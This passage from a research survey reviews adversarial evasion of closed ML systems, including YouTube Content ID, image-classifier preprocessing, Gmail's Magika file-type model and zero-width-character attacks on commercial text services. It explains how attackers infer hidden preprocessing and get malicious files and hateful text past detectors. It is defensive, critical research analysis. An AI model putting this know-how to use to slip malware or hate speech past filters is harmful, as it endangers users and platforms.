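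If the platform uses more than content, an attack that only rewrites the text may have little effect. For example, rewriting a tweet changes none of the nine account features in Madisetty and Desarkar's detector.

An attack's success is harder to count when a platform does something other than block a post. Suppose a researcher alters 100 posts, finds that 60 stay up, and reports a 60% success rate. If the platform has hidden 45 of those 60 from other users, only 15 reached readers.

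The assumption that results are immediate matters most for attacks that work by trial and error. *HateBench* (2025), a test of hate-speech detectors on text from language models, found that most of the attacks needed more than 100 queries to disguise a single text. Those queries take little time on a model running on the researcher's own computer. If a platform's decision took an hour to become apparent, 100 consecutive tries would take more than four days, and the account would have to avoid suspension through 100 suspicious posts.

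*HateBench* also included a check that would improve many evasion studies. Annotators judged whether the disguised texts were still as hateful as the originals, since getting a text past a detector counts as evasion only if the text is still harmful. Excluding an attack that paraphrased the text, between 71.4% and 100% of the disguised texts were still as hateful, depending on the attack, though the sample was only 30 texts.

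### Why testing one layer gives the wrong figure

Take an invented platform that, like Facebook, has four layers, and suppose that they let through 20%, 30%, 50% and 40% of attempts. If the layers act independently, the share that passes all four is

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.012,

or 1.2%. A researcher who builds a stand-in for the last layer and tests nothing else will report 40%, which is 33 times too high as an estimate for the platform. The platform isn't safe at 1.2% either, as a spammer who manages 10,000 attempts gets 120 posts through.

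Multiplying the pass rates works only if attempts that pass one layer are no more or less likely to pass the next. On a real platform they usually are more likely to, because the same qualities help at several layers. Suppose that a tenth of attempts come from careful people with genuine accounts, who pass every layer, and the rest come from crude bots. For each layer's overall pass rate to stay the same, the bots must pass the four layers at about 11%, 22%, 44% and 33%. Almost no bots pass all four, but every careful attempt does, so 10.3% of all attempts get through. That is more than eight times the earlier answer, with the same pass rate at each layer. The four rates alone show only that the total is between zero and 20%, since no more attempts can pass all the layers than pass the strictest one.

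Dependence can also push the total below 1.2%. Engineers may aim a later layer at whatever the earlier ones miss, as Facebook did with DEC, and a flag from one layer can make another stricter. The attack itself may also link the layers. If a spammer needs 100 trial posts to find wording that beats the content classifier, those posts make the automation layer more likely to stop the account. Achieving the 40% success rate against the classifier then lowers the 20% rate against the automation layer, so researchers can't multiply the two rates if they come from separate experiments.

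The formula for Facebook's funnel avoids this problem by using conditional pass rates, but to measure the last rate, a researcher has to test the content classifier on posts that have already passed the other three layers. The platform has those posts, but a public dataset contains a different mixture, so even the 40% may be wrong for the one layer the researcher tested.

### An informed guess about copyright detectors

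Guesses can be much better than this when the builder has a real design to start from. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) studied whether altered music could get past two closed services: Content ID, which YouTube uses to compare uploads with a library of protected works, and AudioTag, a website that identifies songs. The researchers knew neither design, but the team behind Shazam, a popular song-identification app, had published its method in 2003.

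Shazam's method begins with a spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is at each moment. Write φ(x) for the spectrogram of a recording x. The fingerprint ψ(x) marks the peaks:

ψ(x) = 1 wherever φ(x) = maxpool(φ(x)), and 0 elsewhere,

where maxpool replaces each value with the largest one in its neighbourhood. If enough of an upload's fingerprint matches a stored one, the service treats the two recordings as the same. Saadatpanah and colleagues rebuilt this process as a small neural network, which allowed them to compute gradients through a method that involved no learning in the original.

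The researchers easily defeated their own network. They removed 99% of a recording's fingerprint without changing any point in the sound wave by more than 0.038, on a scale from 0 to 1, and people couldn't hear the difference. However, an attack can do this by moving each peak a single step, and a service that locates peaks slightly differently would still recognise the song. The researchers therefore required the peaks to move further. This made the disturbance louder, but the attack could still work if their guess about the service was slightly wrong.

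They then altered 30-second fragments of two hits, one by Stevie Wonder and one by Kesha. Both services recognised the original fragments and missed the altered ones. For comparison, the researchers measured how much random noise it took to get the same result. The table gives the largest change to any point in the sound wave.

| Service | Crafted change | Random noise | Noise ÷ crafted change |
|---|---|---|---|
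| AudioTag | 0.03 | 0.12 | 4.0 |
| YouTube Content ID | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.2 |

The comparison with noise is the best part of the study. Any service will fail if the recording is bad enough, so a successful evasion alone would prove little about the stand-in. A crafted change three or four times smaller than the noise needed to cause a failure is good evidence that the stand-in captured something both services relied on.

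Saadatpanah and colleagues suspected that AudioTag's design resembled their own model, because such small changes defeated it. Their figures support this only weakly. AudioTag may just be more fragile than YouTube, since it also tolerated far less random noise, and the crafted attack's advantage over noise was only slightly larger against AudioTag than against YouTube.

On YouTube the changes were quite noticeable, although listeners could still recognise the songs at once. Anyone uploading pirated music for people to enjoy would have to accept these changes. The 2019 preprint described the disturbance on AudioTag as hard to notice, while the abstract of the version published in 2020 calls the changes audible. With only two songs, the results show that evasion was possible in 2019 but not how often it would have worked. The researchers admit that they were not audio experts and that commercial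 systems probably use trained neural networks instead of hand-made features. They notified the affected companies before publication, and YouTube has had years since then to change its system.

The guess probably worked partly because the task restricts the design. A music fingerprint has to work on a short clip, wherever in the song it begins, and on a poor recording. Far fewer designs can do that than can detect spam, which a platform can find by examining the text, the account or the account's friends. Saadatpanah and colleagues could predict another weakness of copyright detectors from outside. Nearly everything people upload is unprotected, so a service has to avoid false matches and can't flag uploads it is unsure about.

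Apruzzese and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Zheng and colleagues attacked a real speech recogniser that they knew nothing about and could not query. They reasoned that any such system must turn natural speech into text, so an attack with the characteristics of naturally spoken commands should transfer better. As in the music study, the researchers used their knowledge of the subject to make up for some of what they did not know about the system.

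### What researchers attacked between 2019 and 2021

Tests on real services were rare in those years. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from security conferences. They started from 1,549 papers, picked out 131 candidates and excluded 43, for instance because a paper dealt with federated learning, in which many devices train a model together. Two of the researchers then read each of the 88 papers independently and discussed their answers to 12 questions.

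Deep learning was the only kind of ML in 89% of the papers. This focus is a poor match for systems like DEC, whose final stage consists of decision trees. Trees have no gradients, so some gradient-based attacks may not work on them. Images were the test data in 63% of the papers, compared with 5% for malware, phishing and intrusion detection combined, though the share of papers on images fell from more than 75% in 2019 to 50% in 2021.

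About 80% of the papers used what the review calls benchmarks. Its appendix shows that this group also includes models that researchers trained on private data, so in all these papers the researchers made the target themselves. The other 20% experimented on real systems, by a generous definition that also counts very popular models such as the object detector Yolo. The review's full table lists 16 such papers, which is 18% rather than 20%.

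The review's main text almost certainly swaps the share of papers that built only a model with the share that built a system around it. It lists the first as 20%. In the appendix, however, the reviewers report that nearly 80% attacked a single model, explain how they classified the papers, and call the lack of improvement concerning.

Apruzzese and colleagues do not blame the individual papers. An experiment on a home-made image classifier is legitimate, and the blind spot appears only when most of a field runs the same kind of experiment. The percentages cover three years at four conferences, so applying them to current research would require a new count. They also leave out work published elsewhere at the time, such as the copyright study by Saadatpanah and colleagues, which appeared at a machine learning conference.

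## Experiments that measure the cost of not knowing the system

To measure how much an attacker loses by not knowing a real system, researchers have to attack that system repeatedly, rather than a home-made target, and change only what the attacker knows about it. Two studies come close to this design. One put a preprocessing step in front of an image classifier and compared attackers who knew about the step with attackers who didn't. The other began with an exact copy of a model that Gmail used, then withheld parts of that knowledge from the attacker.

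### One hidden step in front of an image classifier

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter!*, studied attackers who can send an image to a classifier and see only the label that comes back. Such an attacker looks for a point between the original image and a differently labelled one where the label flips. The attacker then moves along this border, using the labels of many slightly different images to decide which way to go, and tries to end up as close to the original as possible. If dᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value, the remaining distance is

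‖d‖ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²),

and a smaller distance means a stronger attack.

Sitawarin and colleagues ran four published attacks on ResNet-18, a standard neural network that accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels. They used 1,000 test images, with 5,000 queries for each image. They first attacked the network alone, then added a preprocessing step and attacked again with and without knowledge of that step. The table gives the average distance for one of the attacks, HopSkipJump, when any wrong label counts as success.

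| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker knows it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | n/a | n/a |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Rounding to 16 brightness levels | 9.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

Attackers who did not know the system did worse in every row, but by very different amounts. The pattern was similar for two newer networks. Knowing the system reduced the distance by a factor of about four for the network with resizing in front of it, and by a factor of two for the one with JPEG compression in front of it.

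### Why ignorance is expensive

Most preprocessing discards information, so different images can come out identical. Sitawarin and colleagues call this invariance. If a change d to an image x makes no difference after preprocessing, then

t(x + d) = t(x), and therefore f(t(x + d)) = f(t(x)),

whatever the model f may be. The attacker gets the same label as before and learns nothing about f. Someone who knew t would not have spent a query on that change.

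Nearest-neighbour resizing is the easiest case to work through, because it keeps some pixels unchanged and ignores the others. When it reduces an image from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224, it keeps 50,176 pixels, or about 5%. An attacker who changes one random pixel therefore has about a 95% chance of changing nothing that reaches the model. With ten random pixels, the chance that none of the changes reaches the model is still about 60%.

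The attacks in the study usually change every pixel a little, so part of each change does get through. They waste effort in a different way. Suppose the attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount a. The whole change has length

a × √1,000,000 = 1,000a,

but the part that survives resizing has length

a × √50,176 = 224a.

The attacker's score includes the full 1,000a, although the model receives only 224a. This attacker needs a change about 4.5 times as large to have the same effect as someone who changes only the pixels that matter.

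Sitawarin and colleagues make a similar calculation for cropping. The same calculation, applied to nearest-neighbour resizing, closely predicts their measurements. The second column below is the distance for the network alone, 3.6, multiplied by the ratio of the side lengths.

| Original side length | Predicted distance | Measured, attacker ignores resizing | Measured, attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
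| 256 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 512 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 1,024 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 3.7 |

The close match suggests that nearly all the loss comes from changing pixels that the system discards. More queries don't solve the problem. In tests of another attack with up to 50,000 queries per image, the distance levelled off after about 10,000, and attackers who ignored the preprocessing never caught up with those who accounted for it.

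Rounding and JPEG compression can erase a small change even when it covers the whole image. Yet attackers who knew about these steps needed changes of only 3.1 with rounding and 1.5 with JPEG compression, compared with 3.6 against the network alone. A likely reason is that a tiny change can push a value over a rounding threshold, so the model receives a much larger change. A step that protects a system from uninformed attackers can therefore make it easier for informed ones to attack.

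### What "seven times less effective" means

The study's best-known claim is that one preprocessing step makes existing attacks up to seven times less effective. This figure measures the size of the change after a fixed number of queries, not how often attacks succeed or how many queries they need.

To illustrate the claim, Sitawarin and colleagues cite an increase in distance from 3.7 to 28.5. The 28.5 matches their result for nearest-neighbour resizing with HopSkipJump's default settings. Tuning the attack reduced the distance to 16.5, which is 4.6 times the distance for the network alone. With bilinear resizing, which averages neighbouring pixels, a tuned attack does reach a factor of seven (25.5 compared with 3.6). But an attacker who knows about the bilinear resizing still needs a distance of 6.0, so the resizing itself makes the attack harder, and not knowing about it accounts for a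 factor of about four.

Tuning matters almost as much as knowledge in some of these comparisons, and sometimes more. The results in the first table all use the best of about five settings. With default settings, knowing about the JPEG compression reduced HopSkipJump's distance only from 29.2 to 22.2. A real attacker would have to use additional queries to find better settings, and the 5,000 queries per image don't include them.

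Real services also tend to combine several steps, and knowing the system helped less in tests that combined them. For these tests, Sitawarin and colleagues used a harder attack, which aims for a particular wrong label. It reached a distance of 19.1 against the network alone.

| Steps in front of the network | Attacker ignores them | Attacker knows them |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing, cropping, rounding to 8 bits | 122.4 | 97.9 |
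| Resizing, cropping, JPEG compression | 283.1 | 153.7 |
| Resizing, rounding to 6 bits | 89.8 | 49.0 |

Knowing the system reduced the distance by less than half in each case and left it far above 19.1. The abstract claims that informed attacks work as well as attacks on the model alone, which is true for cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing but not for these combinations.

### When resizing helps the attacker

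An earlier study appears to disagree about whether resizing is an obstacle at all. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, also attacked image classifiers that return only a label, but they wanted to know what an attacker could gain from the resizing step. With images of 672 by 672 pixels and 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump's success rate within a fixed limit on the change was

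- 33% against the network alone,
- 36% against the whole system when the attacker ignored the resizing,
- 74% against the whole system when the attacker exploited it.

On these figures, resizing did no harm to the uninformed attacker and greatly helped the informed one. The two studies seem to disagree mainly because they measure changes differently. Gao and colleagues divide the distance by the resizing ratio, here 3, to compare images of different sizes, while Sitawarin and colleagues use the undivided distance. The division cancels out in comparisons of informed and uninformed attackers, so the studies agree about the value of knowledge. Gao and colleagues found distances of 0.45 for the informed attacker and 1.42 for the uninformed one, a ratio of 3.2, compared with the 3 predicted by the calculation for discarded pixels.

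Gao and colleagues also tested a closed commercial service, Tencent's image analysis API. They sent 3,000 queries for each of 100 photographs, which cost $1.18 per photograph. An attack on small images succeeded 21.8% of the time within a fixed limit, compared with 51.7% for one that used larger images and exploited the resizing. Neither percentage is a whole number, so these rates can't be shares of all 100 photographs. The samples were probably smaller, since the rates would fit 12 out of 55 and 30 out of 58, but the gap is still large.

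*Seeing is Not Believing*, the paper by Xiao and colleagues that introduced image-scaling attacks, had already reported obvious misclassifications on services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun and Baidu as well as Tencent.

Gao and colleagues examined five defences, four of which still left a weakness that an informed attacker could exploit. The fifth replaced each pixel with a random one from its neighbourhood before resizing. An attacker who knows that a system does this still does not know which pixels it will discard, and so has no safe place to hide a change.

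### How cheaply an attacker can find out

Knowing the preprocessing in advance matters less because an attacker can work it out by guessing and checking, using a method that Sitawarin and colleagues developed. The attacker starts with two almost identical images that receive different labels and are so close to the border between them that nearly any disturbance is likely to change one of the labels. The attacker then disturbs both images in a way that the guessed preprocessing would erase completely. Both labels must stay the same if the guess is right, but at least one will probably change if it is wrong. Repeating the test with other disturbances makes a false match less likely.

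They tried this on ten randomly chosen image classifiers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts ML models and lets people query them through an API. Most models on the site come with a description of their preprocessing, so the researchers could check their answers.

| What the attacker has to identify | Average number of queries | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Any central crop | 52 | 1.3 |
| JPEG quality between 50 and 100 | 70 | 22.8 |
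| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 | 543 |
| Resizing to one of seven common sizes | 49 | 6.8 |

An attacker who knows which resizing settings engineers usually choose can skip hundreds of queries, because seven common sizes and two common resizing methods give only 14 possibilities. If the system resizes to an arbitrary size, the search takes many queries because the attacker has to try the candidates one after another. The total then depends heavily on how soon the right one comes up.

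Even 632 queries are few compared with the 5,000 the study allowed for each image, and the attacker has to identify the preprocessing only once. On a poster about the work, Sitawarin and colleagues note that identifying one step usually takes fewer queries than producing one adversarial example. If a closed system returns labels promptly, an attacker can therefore soon identify ordinary preprocessing.

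The evidence for this is still limited. Sitawarin and colleagues report how many queries they needed but not how often they identified the wrong step, and ten models is a small sample. The method works only if the right step is on the attacker's list, so an unusual step developed in-house could defeat it. Hugging Face was also a convenient target because its API returned a label for every query, and the models were ordinary image classifiers whose operators had no reason to treat repeated, nearly identical images as a sign of attack.

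### A public model inside Gmail

In Gmail, the attacker could start with complete knowledge of one component. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) explains that advanced malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every attachment. Gmail first looks for signatures of known malware. It then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of the tools Gmail uses to identify file types is Magika, a neural network that Google has released publicly.

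If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF, Gmail may send the file to a scanner for Windows programs, which isn't designed to find malicious PDFs. The attacker can then get past the PDF scanner without fooling it. Google had not designed Magika to withstand such attacks, and Magika's developers had said so. Gmail adopted it anyway because it recognised many important file types more accurately than the older tools.

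At the time of the study, Gmail used the same model weights as the public release. Nasr and colleagues suspected this and tested it by sending several files through Gmail and comparing the results with the public model's behaviour. So anyone could download an exact copy of the model, even though Gmail itself was closed.

The public code also shows Magika's preprocessing, which keeps only the first 512 bytes of a file, 512 from the middle and the last 512. In a file of three million bytes, these 1,536 bytes are about one in 2,000. Changing any other byte has no effect on the prediction, just like changing the pixels discarded when an image is resized, but here the attacker knows from the start which bytes can affect the prediction.

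Nasr and colleagues measured how easily Magika could be fooled, using 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that it recognised. They first allowed any change, even one that would stop a file from opening, so many of the altered files would have been useless to an attacker. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of the files, and for more than half of them it took fewer than three.

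They then repeated the attack on seven formats, including PDF, ZIP, Word documents and JavaScript, and required every altered file to remain valid. It now took 13 bytes to reach 90%, and with enough changes the attack worked on every file. The second test covered only seven of the 113 types, so the increase from five bytes to 13 can't be attributed entirely to keeping files valid. If Nasr and colleagues used the same collection throughout, as they state, those seven types contributed 70 files.

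Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of bytes reflects the model more than the attacker's effort, because an attacker could change a thousand bytes if the malware still worked. They confirmed that the malware still worked for the files in their Gmail demonstration, but not across all the formats. The 90% figures measure misclassifications by Magika, so they don't mean that Gmail would deliver 90% of altered malware.

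### The test on Gmail itself

Nasr and colleagues tested the full system with one malicious PDF from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. They altered the file so that Magika no longer classified it as a PDF, then sent it through Gmail to a second account of their own, where it arrived.

One delivery proves that this file could get through. If that was the only attempt, the result is consistent with any true success rate above about 5%, at 95% confidence. The researchers don't report how many other files they tried, if any.

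A more serious weakness is the lack of a reported control. Nasr and colleagues chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners had failed to detect, so that Gmail's signature check would not stop it before it reached Magika. Gmail's specialised PDF scanner might have missed it too, in which case sending it to the wrong scanner made no difference. They could have tested this by sending the original PDF under the same conditions. If Gmail had blocked the original and delivered the altered version, the alteration would convincingly explain why the file got through. According to a diagram in the paper, Gmail would have detected the unaltered file, but the account of the experiment includes no such comparison.

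The researchers also had to get past more than Magika. Gmail blocked files with the extension .exe before they reached the model, and a malicious PDF with its .pdf extension appeared to go straight to the PDF scanner. The researchers therefore gave the test file no extension, and they also had to deal with older tools that recognise file types by fixed patterns. The missing extension could make the attachment less useful to a criminal. The file opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of the Linux operating system, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension.

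All ten researchers worked at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, when they did the study, and seven of them had co-written the paper that introduced Magika. Gmail's staff gave permission for the test in advance. The attack on Magika didn't depend on the researchers working at Google, because an outsider could have downloaded the model and computed the same changes to a file. The researchers describe the rest of Gmail's defences much as outsiders would, writing that Gmail "likely employs a defense-in-depth strategy". Working at Google mattered more for getting permission and for repairing the system afterwards.

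### What happens when the attacker has only a copy

Nasr and colleagues then asked how much protection Google would gain by keeping Gmail's version of Magika secret. In these tests, the attacker knows the public design and collects similar training data, but has to attack a stand-in model and hope that the same attack works on Gmail's. The researchers gathered 20 million files from sources similar to Google's to train the stand-ins.

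The simplest defence is to retrain Magika from a different random starting point and keep the new weights private. An attacker with one stand-in model, trained in the same way, succeeded only 35% of the time after changing ten bytes. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the 90% they achieved using the model itself. This comparison slightly understates the gap, because the attack using the model itself needed only five bytes. The 90% figure is for the unconstrained attack, not the 13-byte attack that kept files valid.

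The drop to 35% is striking because the stand-in had the same architecture and preprocessing as the target and similar training data, and differed mainly in the randomness of training. A researcher imitating Twitter's spam detector has to guess its architecture, preprocessing and training data, so there is little reason to expect a single stand-in to do better there.

An attacker can recover much of the lost success rate by training more stand-ins and looking for a change that fools all of them at once. Such a change is more likely to exploit something the target has also learned, rather than an accident of one model's training. Adding even one retrained copy as a stand-in raised the success rate considerably, and as the number of copies grew, the rate approached that of an attack on the target itself.

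Giving the private model a different architecture also made transfer harder. The attacker could train stand-ins with various architectures, but this didn't guarantee success. Nasr and colleagues varied the number and size of the layers within Magika's general design, and required every version to classify at least 95% of files correctly. The result therefore applies to an attacker who knows roughly what kind of model to build. It doesn't show how well an attack would transfer from a neural network to a different kind of model, such as the decision trees in Facebook's DEC.

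Hidden preprocessing also reduced transfer significantly. This test assumed that Google's private model still read 1,536 bytes, but from slightly different places in the file. A single stand-in that read the wrong bytes did poorly. With up to 4,096 stand-ins, each reading from different places, the attacker could exceed 90% success. Nasr and colleagues also simulated an attacker who sends crafted files to the target and uses its classifications to narrow down which bytes it reads. This requires fewer stand-ins, but the attacker must see the classifications, and someone who sends an attachment through Gmail would normally find out only whether it arrived.

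The main results with stated numbers are as follows.

| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Files that Magika misclassifies |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, any change allowed | 5 | 90% |
| The model itself, seven formats, files stay valid | 13 | 90% |
| One retrained copy, any change allowed | 10 | 35% |
| 512 stand-ins, against the deployed defence | 50 | 20% |

### A secret that is hard to guess

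The last row comes from a defence that Google now uses in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues had first tried to train a private model to resist altered files. This worked against small changes, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded almost every time. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% when it covered ten-byte changes and to below 90% when it covered fifteen. Another method made the public and private models respond differently to small changes, but an attacker with enough stand-ins could overcome that too.

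Their final design scrambles the input with a secret key before the model receives it. It uses one round of operations from AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies at least ten. Full encryption would make the bytes look random, leaving the model no pattern to learn, and accuracy fell sharply as they added rounds. A single round preserved enough of the pattern for the model to classify files and added less than a microsecond per file.

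This is still hidden preprocessing, though it is much harder to guess than a resizing method. An attacker can try 14 common ways to resize an image, or train thousands of models that read from different parts of a file, but an AES key has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values. Nasr and colleagues trained 512 stand-in models with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. Even when the attacks changed 50 bytes, only 20% of them worked on the protected model.

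Some of that 20% may not come from transfer, because random changes to many bytes can also cause the model to make mistakes. The attacker may therefore have gained little or nothing from the 512 stand-ins. However, the secret key protects only against attackers who have to work from copies. Someone who obtained the private model and its key could attack it directly, and Nasr and colleagues warn that an attacker with a large enough budget might also succeed by querying the system itself.

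## Testing closed systems by sending them inputs

Google's researchers had an exact copy of one of Gmail's models and permission to test the service. Outsiders usually have neither, but they can send inputs to a closed system and study its outputs. Showing that the system fails on certain inputs may take only two queries. Finding the component that caused the failure, or identifying which components the company used, is harder because many different systems would produce the same outputs.

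### How much an answer can reveal

A service may return a single label, a label with a score, scores for several or all labels, or generated text. Apruzzese and colleagues complain that most papers on query-based attacks describe the output only as "a probability", which doesn't specify whether the attacker sees one number or many.

A label usually reveals little, because the sender already knows what it should be. Take a classifier of handwritten digits that is right 98% of the time. With ten possible answers, a label could in principle carry log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If the sender knows which digit the image shows, the average is at most

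0.98 log₂(1/0.98) + 0.02 log₂(1/0.02) + 0.02 log₂ 9 ≈ 0.2 bits.

Researchers can learn more from a label by choosing inputs whose label is hard to predict. Sitawarin and colleagues used images on the border between two labels to identify preprocessing steps. Scores give more information than labels, even for inputs whose label is easy to predict. Two models may both label an image as a 7, but one gives that label a score of 0.97 and the other 0.91, and the second-highest score may be for 1 in one model and 9 in the other.

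Generated text can contain even more information, but it is hard to compare. A sentence has many correct translations, and language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to the same prompt don't prove that anything has changed.

### A change that readers cannot see

Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, tested 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They inserted zero-width characters, which readers can't see, into 1,094 hateful sentences. One version had a single hidden character in each negative word, and the other had one between every pair of adjacent letters in the word.

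The table gives the median results for ten of the services. For the detectors and sentiment analysers, the number is the toxicity or negativity score. For the translators, it measures how closely the Italian translation of the altered sentence matches that of the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Service | Original | One hidden character per word | Hidden characters throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
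| Google Perspective | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon sentiment | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google sentiment | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM sentiment | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft sentiment | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Amazon translation | n/a | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| IBM translation | n/a | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Google translation | n/a | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Microsoft translation | n/a | 0.47 | 0.34 |

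In one case, Google Translate turned a death threat into the Italian for "I love you". Pajola and Conti had not aimed for that translation, and they acknowledge that an attacker using this method can make a system's answer wrong but can't choose the wrong answer it gives.

The finding that 11 of the 12 services were vulnerable is based on a low standard, since any shift in the scores counted. A website that removed comments scoring above 0.8 on Google Perspective would still have caught more than half of the altered sentences. Pajola and Conti describe three of the 11 as fairly resistant and the other eight as heavily affected.

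The evidence that the hidden characters caused the failures is good, because the two versions of each sentence were otherwise identical. This reasoning assumes that a service answers the same sentence the same way each time, which a researcher can check by sending each original again.

### Why the failure did not reveal its cause

An outsider sees only the bad translation, but Google Translate could have gone wrong in several places. Its preprocessing might have dropped the altered word, replaced it with a marker for unknown words, or broken it into pieces, leaving the model to translate a damaged sentence. Or the preprocessing might have passed the sentence on intact to a model that had rarely seen such characters in training. Some translation systems also put placeholders in a sentence and fill them in after the model has finished, so the mistake could have happened then.

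Pajola and Conti tried to narrow this down by attacking classifiers they built themselves. The table shows how often four of these, all recurrent neural networks, mistook negative tweets for positive ones.

| How the classifier handles text | Original | One hidden character per word | Hidden characters throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads words, drops unknown ones | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Reads words, marks unknown ones | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
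| Reads characters, drops unknown ones | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Reads characters, marks unknown ones | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |

Adding more hidden characters did no further damage to the classifiers that read whole words, because a single one already stopped them from recognising the word. It did reduce the performance of the classifier that read characters and marked the unknown ones. The third row is slightly odd because its three figures differ, when dropping the hidden characters should restore the original tweet exactly and give identical results.

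Pajola and Conti then looked for these patterns in the commercial services. IBM's scores worsened as the number of hidden characters grew, so they suggested that IBM's services read text by character and mark unknown characters. They suggested that the two hate-speech detectors also read by character, because the attack did them little harm. The evidence for this second suggestion is weaker. Google Perspective's scores barely changed between one hidden character and many, which is the pattern of a classifier that reads by word.

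The translation systems behaved least like the home-made classifiers. Two of them ignored a single hidden character but not several, which none of the classifiers did. Pajola and Conti say the reason is unclear. Many translation systems split words into fragments, a design Pajola and Conti did not test.

If preprocessing had simply removed the hidden characters, the translation would have stayed the same. It got worse, so some trace of the characters got through. Whether that is a fault in the preprocessing depends on what Google's engineers expected the model to handle.

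### A test that could separate the explanations

Pajola and Conti propose removing hidden characters before the model receives a sentence. They also suggest that a service could detect attacks by comparing its answers to the original and cleaned versions of each sentence it receives. This comparison helps the operator but not an outsider looking for the fault, because an outsider who cleans an altered sentence and sends it again is just sending the sentence as it was before the alteration.

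A better test would use visible sentences that imitate what the model might have received. Suppose the altered sentence looks like "I hate this album" on screen but has hidden characters inside "hate".

| If preprocessing | The altered sentence should get the same answer as |
|---|---|
| drops the word | "I this album" |
| marks the word as unknown | "I", an invented word, "this album" |
| splits the word into letters | "I h a t e this album" |

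If a sentiment analyser gave identical scores to an altered version of "I hate this album" and to "I this album", and did the same for fifty other such pairs, preprocessing had probably dropped the word before the sentence reached the model. The fault would then lie in the preprocessing. If none of the sentences made to imitate preprocessing matched the altered sentence's score, the true explanation would not be among those tested, and the model could still be at fault.

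The test works best on services that return precise scores. If a service returned only labels, wrong explanations would often match its output by chance, and a researcher would need many more test sentences. A developer with access to the system could settle the question by running one sentence and looking at what the preprocessing passed to the model.

### Predicting how a hidden network was built

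Other researchers have tried to identify components without looking for a failure first. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) describes training 10,000 small networks to read handwritten digits, with varied layers, training methods and training data. The researchers discarded any network with less than 98% accuracy and combined some of the others into groups, which gave them 11,282 classifiers.

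They then sent the same 100 images to 5,000 of these classifiers and trained another network to predict 12 properties of a classifier from its outputs. The table shows the network's average accuracy on 1,000 classifiers that were not used to train it.

| What the classifier returns for each image | Properties predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Scores for all ten digits | 73.4% |
| The ten digits ranked by likelihood | 69.7% |
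| Only the least likely digit | 54.4% |
| Only the most likely digit | 39.5% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 34.9% |

Some properties were much easier to predict than others. Given full scores, the network predicted with 95% accuracy whether a classifier used max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small area. Its accuracy was only 54% when predicting whether it was given one classifier or a group, compared with 50% for guessing.

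Oh and colleagues conclude that 100 single-label answers reveal a great deal about a model. Their figures support this when each answer is the digit the model ranks least likely, but few services would have reason to return that. When each answer was the ordinary label, the digit ranked most likely, the improvement over guessing was less than five percentage points, as one would expect, since accurate classifiers nearly always agree on that label.

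Researchers got more information from ordinary labels by designing the images they sent. For example, they optimised one image so that classifiers with max pooling would tend to label it a 1 and the rest would tend to label it a 0. That single label revealed whether a classifier used max pooling with about 95% accuracy. Using one designed image for each property raised the average accuracy across properties to 52.7%, and using 100 designed images with the classifier's scores for every digit raised it to 80.1%. The images don't look like digits, so a company that checks its inputs might notice them.

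An outsider also has to guess what kinds of network to train for comparison. When the targets differed from all of those networks in some respect, such as having more layers, the method with 100 designed images kept at least 70% of its advantage over chance. But the targets and the comparison networks all learned from the same collection of digits. *DREAM* (2023) identifies this as a serious limitation, because outsiders can seldom get a target's training data, and proposes a method that doesn't require it.

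In a more realistic test, Oh and colleagues used 19 publicly available image classifiers from five network families. After 100 queries, they identified the correct family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then measured how much knowing the family helped an attacker who alters images.

| What the attacker knows | Altered images misclassified |
|---|---|
| The exact network | 100% |
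| The correct family | 86.2% |
| The family predicted from queries | 85.7% |
| Neither, so the attack targets several families | 82.2% |

Identifying the family was easy but improved the attack by only 3.5 percentage points. The networks also misclassified about 30% of the unaltered images, so the percentages overstate what the attacks achieved.

### Finding the public model inside a service

Many companies train only a small classifier themselves and run it on the output of a public encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, developed a way to find out which encoder a service uses.

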